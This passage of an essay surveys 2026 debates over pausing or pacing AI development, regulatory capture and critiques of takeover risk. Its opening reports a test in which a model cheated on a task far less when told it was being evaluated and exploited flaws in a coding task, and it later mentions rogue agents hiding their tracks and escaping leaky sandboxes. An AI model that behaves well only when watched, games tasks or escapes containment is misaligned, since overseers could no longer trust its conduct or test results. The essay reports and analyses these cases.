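In November the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes its behaviour on a task that tempts it to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous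 version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of a wider set of such tasks, but it exploited the flaws of an ordinary programming task about as readily as another recent Claude model.

This work took a few days, mostly on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It concerns cheating, not a hidden wish for power, and the model was told about the test instead of working it out. Still, it fits the OpenAI researcher's prediction that good behaviour will depend on who seems to be looking. It also counts slightly against the researcher's pessimism, because a single outsider exposed the difference by adding one sentence. But the researcher suspects that today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour anyone can take as evidence. If the researcher is right, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would improve safety much less than he expects.

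The same argument complicates the case for a temporary halt. If no test can show that a more capable model is safe, then no test can show when it is safe to resume development. The halt would have to last until researchers found some other kind of evidence, perhaps by reading a model's aims from its internal workings, and it would be permanent if they never did.

### What the campaign groups want

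The organisations that campaign for a halt differ on what to forbid and for how long.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that has studied the alignment problem since long before the current companies existed, wants a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips, check what their owners do with them, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.
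- PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. An international agency would supervise it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.
- ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, starts with national law. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) would have countries prohibit superintelligence and AI that improves other AI, license large training runs, and then bind one another by treaty. The aim is to keep superintelligence from being built for 20 years.
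- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence makes lifting it depend partly on public support, so of the four positions it follows most directly from the argument about consent.

The last three also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which supports keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In Congress, a September bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar combines two of these ideas, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause until a regulator has written rules.

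MIRI wants action before anything terrible happens because it considers today's AI failures a poor guide to future ones. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that models caught plotting in tests look "kind of silly" and make silly mistakes, according to the record at openparliament.ca. He worries that the companies intend to build systems much smarter than people but still do not know how to give them goals reliably.

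### Inspecting a halt

Supporters of a halt can also argue that it would be easier to verify than pacing. Amodei's fifth principle relies on an agency to judge safeguards, and a company with billions at stake would contest its findings. Under a halt, inspectors would mainly need to know whether a large training run was taking place. Such runs need thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

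A halt would be easiest to verify at the beginning. People would go on using existing AI, so data centres would stay open, and inspectors would have to distinguish chips that serve customers from chips that train a new model. Better algorithms would also let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch for smaller and less visible sites each year. Partly for this reason, MIRI's researchers want to ban dangerous research as well as large training runs, but research can take place on a laptop. A halt of two or three years is probably easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development, but it is much less clear that a 20-year halt would be.

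### Two replies

Amodei replies that a halt is infeasible and would favour authoritarian states. His argument is strong against a halt by one company or by the United States alone. Companies can stop briefly, as OpenAI did in August when it suspended training of its latest models for two weeks, according to The Straits Times. But America's lead over China is short, and a long unilateral halt would erase it.

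However, the campaign groups are mostly asking for an international halt, and the reply is weaker against that proposal. The third step of Amodei's own plan depends on an agreement with China. If China would accept verified limits on the growth of AI, it is not obvious why it would refuse a verified stop, which would at least not lock in an American lead that export controls were widening. A stop may well be harder to negotiate because each side would have to give up more, but that does not show that it is infeasible.

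How much it matters who builds superintelligence first also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. MIRI's leaders think that almost anyone who built it with current methods would lose control of it, in which case an authoritarian winner would be no worse than a democratic one. On an estimate like Hubinger's, humanity may well survive, and whoever wins the race could hold enormous power. People therefore have good reason to share Amodei's fear of a halt that China ignores if they put the risk of takeover at 10%, but very little if they put it at 90%.

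The second reply concerns enforcement. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for pausing development. The Internet Governance Project (2026) criticised the idea, arguing that every state and business would have a strong incentive to defect. It also argued that even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, the others could not force it to comply, and that a pause that did work would require monitoring and controlling computing worldwide.

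These objections apply to Amodei's third step too, so they do little to favour pacing over a halt. The objection about incentives also assumes that leading in AI is an advantage. A government that believed the warnings would see less to gain from cheating, because it might end up with a system it could not control. Few governments believe them that firmly at present, so the objection still stands. The worry about surveillance is the hardest to answer. Watching a few hundred large data centres would resemble existing arms control, but the longer a halt lasted, the more ordinary computers inspectors would need to watch, and none of the four groups has an easy way to avoid that.

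## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Campaigners for a halt accept the developers' warnings as sincere, but critics ask what a company gains by issuing them. They give three answers: the warnings help the company obtain rules that keep rivals out, they advertise its product shortly before it sells shares, or they draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Critics often combine these charges, though each depends on different conditions. A company profits from regulatory capture only if a law passes, whereas it can profit from the advertising even if no legislator listens. Distraction works best if legislators debate takeover for years and pass nothing about surveillance or weapons.

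### Sacks against Clark

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In it, he discussed being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark argued against people who play the technology down, and called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*).

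David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, adds that he held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that within about a week Amodei published a rebuttal and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side.

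Sacks alleged a motive and Anthropic denied it, but an outsider can learn little from that exchange. It is more useful to ask how a company could make money from a law that restricts it.

### How a rule can profit the firms it binds

This case usually starts from the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler listed four favours an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Established firms tend to prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in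 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell even though freight grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in every year.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He also overstated his thesis, and a ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Some of Stigler's own evidence shows politics helping small firms. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. Legislators may well favor AI start-ups in the same way.

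Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, offers a weaker version of it that fits AI better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that a rule can protect the public and still shelter big firms from competition. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. Many smaller banks closed after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 made banking safer and more expensive to administer. So even if someone showed that a rule favoured Anthropic, the rule could still be good.

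Public-spirited people often help such rules pass. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, illustrated this with American laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal drink when the bars are shut. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that regulators are content too, because such a law is easy to administer.

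Sixteen years later Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, stressed that the bootleggers care about a rule's details more than its purpose. They would never back a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want to reduce competition without reducing drinking. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who no longer had to fear that power companies would switch to cleaner coal from the west.

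An article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. It casts safety advocates, most of them sincere, as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. The companies have a motive to seek regulation because competition is fierce. Quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the technical lead has passed between five or six firms, with another ten close behind. The developers are an unusual case for the theory, however, because the same people give the warnings and sell the product. Yandle had seen something similar in climate politics, where there were bootleggers "in Baptist costumes".

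### A compliance bill for two firms

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for outside testing, security audits and incident reporting, which together cost $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. The invented figures below are for two firms that each start with a profit of 10% of revenue.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
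| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after the law | $1.98 billion | Loss of $10 million |

The small developer must now raise money, sell itself or close. But the large one is also $20 million worse off, so it has no reason to want the law unless it gains from its rival's trouble. If it took over all the small firm's sales at its usual margin, it would earn another $10 million, so it would need to absorb two such rivals to break even. It might gain more by raising prices. A 0.1% increase on $20 billion of sales brings in $20 million, so the large firm would profit from the law if weaker competition let it raise prices by more than that.

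Exempting small firms removes most of this advantage. Amodei's November outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the small developer would pay nothing and the law would slightly favour it. The law might still hurt a company that is catching up and about to cross the threshold, but by then the company may be spending a billion dollars on one training run, and another $20 million adds only 2%. In an anonymous interview in early 2024, an economist at an American think tank said that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

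Licences are a more serious worry than fees. A company with products on sale keeps earning while an agency takes six months to decide whether it may train its next model, but a newcomer earns nothing and spends its investors' money. The agency would also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, and it would probably learn what is normal from the companies that already have safeguards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn for it to dominant companies that have a stake in the answer. Fast technical change and the concentration of resources in a few firms make the problem worse. Amodei's second and fifth principles, which together come close to a licence to train, therefore deserve more suspicion on these grounds than his testing requirements.

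Other details of Amodei's outline conflict with what a bootlegger would want. Yandle thought that industries prefer uniform federal statutes to ordinary lawsuits for damages, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas and lets injured people sue even a company that has complied with the law.

### What industry has lobbied for

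Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed the anonymous economist for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts from think tanks and campaign groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked what the companies wanted from policy and how they pursued it, then coded the transcripts.

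Most interviewees feared that the companies would obtain weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory incumbents seek strict ones. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them, the economist and an executive at a think tank, doubted that it was happening. The executive said that developers were not yet seeking barriers to competitors because they had not managed to commercialise their products.

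In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies exert influence through agenda-setting. They named direct advocacy in 13 and academia in 10. Agenda-setting included telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China, offering a company's own safety policy as the model for a law, and steering discussion into technical details that the company knows better than anyone else in the room. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also cite evidence that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

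Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that the companies had captured American AI policy. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a rule that serves the public does not count. Wei and colleagues' definition is sensible, but applying it requires first deciding which rules serve the public interest, and the interviewees offered 14 different goals for regulation.

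The interviews predate everything Amodei asked for in 2026. At least one of the experts' reasons no longer holds, because Anthropic has since commercialised its products very successfully and now has a market position to protect.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different material in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports, then found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kints were attempts to control the narrative, mostly by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion or contentious readings of existing law on matters such as copyright and privacy. Press articles record only the influence that journalists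 notice, so they may miss a private conversation with a legislator about a licensing clause. Still, neither study gives much support to the idea that the industry as a whole has been campaigning for strict law. If Anthropic is doing so, it differs from most of the industry.

Even some opponents of central regulation doubt that AI companies seek it to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but grants that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives more weight to pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, which might want to use a regulator to slow AI down.

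### Danger as a selling point

A simpler charge is that the warnings are advertising. Investors and customers find it hard to judge how capable a model is, and they discount boasts. A warning also implies that a model is capable, but it is more believable because companies rarely volunteer bad news about their products. If an executive says that AI agents may soon be able to seize the whole internet, a listener may conclude that those agents could also do ordinary office work, such as accounting.

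Quartz called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. It allowed that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. The timing is weak evidence, because AI companies update their products so often that an essay and an update could easily coincide by chance.

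The prospect of share sales strengthens the charge. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in September that both companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital ahead of going public. In a Tech Policy Press response to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf adds that Anthropic was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market for its products. Karpf believes Amodei is sincerely worried, but "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, since long before any share sale was close.

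The charge also explains claims that a product is capable, which flatter it, better than claims that its developer cannot reliably control it. A bank choosing software to handle its payments would surely prefer agents that never attack strangers. Someone who only wanted to advertise would talk about the country of geniuses and leave out the chance that it turns on its makers. A warning might still help to sell shares if investors take the admission as a sign of honesty, or assume the company that worries most will solve the problem first. Judging whether such motives explain what the executives said requires evidence about their conduct over many years.

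### Whether talk of takeover crowds out present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, argued in the same Associated Press story that the warnings are a distraction. Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about unproven threats, she said, than about data centres' effect on the environment, mass surveillance, hacking incidents or war. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said, while present risks lose priority. She pointed out that AI systems in military use already help to kill people.

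Hacking seems out of place among her examples, because Amodei's September warning started from the attack on Hugging Face and drew a great deal of attention to it. Her other examples are harder to answer, because none of Amodei's five principles would limit a data centre's use of water or an army's choice of targets.

The complaint is several years old. *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to it, quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and doubts the causal ones. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not show that anyone neglected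 present harms as a result.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later two experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

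The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Belief in the immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although it should have fallen if such news distracts people. The rise in the third study was small enough to be chance once the researchers had corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

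In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop, but half the people in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so an effect confined to British readers remains possible.

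These large experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry that takeover stories use up. They are less informative about Shoker's complaint, because participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on surveillance. Participants also saw only a few headlines, not months of coverage. They came from an online panel balanced by sex and ideology, so they may not represent the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Settling that would require counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after a wave of warnings.

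### The same suspicion, opposite laws

People who agree that the companies are serving themselves disagree about almost everything that should follow. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wants fewer rules. According to the Associated Press, he blames the calls to slow AI down on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that trades in fear. Two days after Amodei's September essay, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks had asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Amodei would answer with the obstacles he named in that essay, competitive pressure and antitrust law.

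Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare, distrusts the companies at least as much as Sacks does. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". She asked Congress for strict regulation, written with advice from independent experts and the communities most affected. She wanted it to hold companies accountable for harm they have already done, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest players.

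Sacks and Greer agree that the warnings serve the companies, but a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Sacks thinks the companies have exaggerated it, while Greer thinks the technology is dangerous whatever its makers hope to gain by admitting it. They also fear different kinds of regulatory capture. Sacks fears that the companies will obtain strict rules that crush start-ups, which is a reason to want less regulation. Greer fears that they will obtain weak rules they can ignore, which is a reason to want more. Research on lobbying up to 2025 fits Greer's fear somewhat better.

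The accusers can also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups stand to gain if those start-ups escape regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture for this reason. Their examples include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had promised to fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Dismissing Amodei's warnings for self-interest alone would mean dismissing much of the campaign against them too.

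The critics' most useful disagreement is about who should oversee the companies. The R Street article would leave much of the oversight to private bodies, such as standard-setters and insurers, which would compete to be known for reliable judgments. It gives credit-rating agencies as an example of how this can work. This is a poor example, because before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

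Karpf sees the same danger in Amodei's embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who depend on Anthropic's goodwill would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff do, he expects them to apply for those jobs eventually. If they earn the same, he assumes the money will come from Anthropic's backers. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

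Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei asked governments to make such evaluators compulsory. But requiring companies by law to admit evaluators doesn't settle who pays them. Congress could answer much of Karpf's objection by charging every frontier company a levy and letting a public agency choose the evaluators and set their salaries.

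## The case that takeover is not near and hasty law would do harm

Critics who think Amodei is sincere but mistaken make two claims, which people often conflate. The first is that takeover is further off, or easier to prevent, than the developers think. The second is that laws written in a hurry, for machines that do not yet exist, would do more harm than good. Someone can accept either claim without the other, since a clumsy law could do harm even if the danger is real, and a remote danger might still justify a law that imposes little burden.

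### AI as normal technology

The fullest case that takeover is not near is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They argue that AI should be treated as a tool, not a separate species, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

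Those who think takeover is not near distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Forecasters of takeover often assume that capability leads directly to power, but an AI that plans brilliantly may have no money, passwords or machinery to carry out its plans. People usually grant those things gradually, after a system has proved reliable with less at stake. An AI that took its instructions too literally would probably make obvious mistakes in less important work long before anyone let it run a power grid.

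Adoption is also slow. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people and organisations change their habits. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. A sudden advance in the laboratory therefore reaches the rest of society late and unevenly, which leaves time to build controls. Engineers can limit what an AI system can access, record what it does, require approval for risky actions and shut it off, all without first solving alignment.

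The obvious reply is that an AI can hack into systems without permission. The swarm in Amodei's September warning would seize power, and even a hospital that had never adopted AI would be exposed because its computers are online. Two days after that warning, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They now call cyberattack an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously, and they think it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage from defenders to attackers.

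They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had not expected AI to improve at hacking as fast as it did.

They still hold the continuity hypothesis, which is that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it becomes very harmful. This reasonably fits the events of summer 2026, when rogue agents did little damage, hid their tracks badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. It is less reassuring about later models if they learn to recognise when someone is watching. Gradual change can also weaken control. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" until nobody can stop the system.

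### The exception for self-improvement

In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). This is a very large exception, because Amodei and Pachocki expect such a discontinuity. Much of their disagreement with Narayanan is about whether AI can soon do AI research without people.

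He thinks that so far it cannot. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and long, open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, frontier agents wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected.

That distinction is less reassuring than it looks, because much AI research can also be checked. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with improved models, so their answer could change.

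The two camps' forecasts are closer than their slogans suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, still put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence next year, said more than 50%. Christiano gave a more alarming estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026): a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

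Even by Erdil's estimate, legislators face a one-in-five chance of something extraordinary within about two years. He and Kokotajlo agreed that this lower figure is enough to call for a serious plan. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can accept the direction and still dispute the speed and extent.

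### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He argues on technical grounds that the industry is building the wrong kind of machine. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that current systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they manipulate language. In January, according to a summary by NYU (2026), he warned of a "dead end" and called for systems that understand and reason about the physical world. An AI attempting a takeover would have to do a great deal of predicting the results of its own actions, and LeCun thinks a language model lacks the internal model of the world it would need for this, even though it has read countless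 descriptions of events such as a glass falling.

In talks since 2023, he has also argued mathematically that language models should be almost certain to fail at long tasks. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

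The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions have not held. Models can notice some mistakes and go back, and outside tools catch others, so one error need not make the whole task fail. Coding agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

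LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Even Erdil predicts that robots in 2027 will manage only simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This matters for permanent human disempowerment, since somebody has to keep the power stations running, but much less for a botnet, which requires no physical work.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about this year's incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable". Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not think the problem is solved, because controls that contain today's agents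 may not contain more capable ones.

LeCun also called Amodei "deluded" and the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", so he largely rejects the theory that the warnings are advertising. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company is betting on a different approach.

### Huang's 0%

Jensen Huang's view hardened during 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reported him saying in March that "warning is good, scaring is less good". By July he was cautioning Washington against "science fiction" and said he feared the government might overcorrect, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). In September he told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his statement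 weeks earlier that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. But TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reported that he returned to a similar idea a few days after the CBS interview, saying that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down.

Huang's estimate of zero is too confident for any forecast about a new technology, and he gave no calculation to support it. It also concerns a different warning from Amodei's, since the world could easily survive until 2030 and still suffer an internet-wide botnet in 2027.

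Huang's better argument is that safety is an engineering problem, and that governments should hold companies to existing law before writing new law. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying of the developers, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He has a point about competition law, since Amodei wants government support for coordination that antitrust rules may forbid. But he is wrong about liability, at least in Amodei's case, because the November outline would let injured people sue even companies that comply with the new rules. Huang also suspects the developers of "ulterior reasons", so he belongs partly with the critics who doubt their sincerity. He has a clear interest of his own, because Nvidia sells the chips and a slowdown could mean fewer orders.

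### What a premature law would cost

The argument against hasty law does not depend on these forecasts being exactly right. Its premise is that legislators would have to imagine the systems they were regulating. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, summarises their view that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, a law that confined powerful AI to a few licensed companies would leave everyone dependent on those companies' security and reduce the number of outsiders able to find faults.

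Amodei's experience with Anthropic's safety requirements supports these critics. Letting an agency revise the rules would help only if it had the staff and political freedom to drop the ones that did not work.

Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download their weights and run or alter them, so developers cannot recall the models or monitor their users. A rule requiring either would amount to a ban. When the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He also defended open models against regulation driven by fear in a keynote at a United Nations event, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). Huang similarly thinks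 strict rules could stifle start-ups.

An exemption for companies below the frontier protects most start-ups, but not an open developer that catches up. The comparison with books also has limits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Nobody can withdraw that ability now. An American law would not have prevented it either, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want defences that work even when capable models are widely available.

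Delaying advanced AI would also postpone its benefits. Suppose, hypothetically, that it would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A law that delayed it by one year would then lead to a million deaths, equal to one in 8,000 people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by 0.0125 percentage points. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10%, that reduction should be easy to achieve, provided the extra year is used to reduce the risk. On Huang's estimate of 0%, there is no risk to reduce, so no delay could be worthwhile.

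Slow adoption also weakens this argument. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials, which take years, are a bottleneck for new medicines. If so, a year's pause at the frontier would delay most cures by less than a year, because researchers would still be testing drugs that existing AI had helped to find. Restrictions on using AI that already works do more harm. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Pacing would not restrict those uses.

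### How far behind is China?

The most influential objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down just because America did, and might well catch up. Proponents argue that America's lead is short and that whoever leads in AI will gain economic and military power. President Trump made the latter point in September when he said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS." If China caught up, proponents say, the world would get equally dangerous systems a little later, from an authoritarian government that outsiders cannot inspect.

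The size of the lead depends on the measure. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated this gap from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of capabilities and has published separate estimates for cybersecurity and computing. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, including private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

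| Measure | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, best open model (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Capabilities index, open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks, open models | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, open models | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
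| Cybersecurity, open models | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres | About 7% of the world's largest | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

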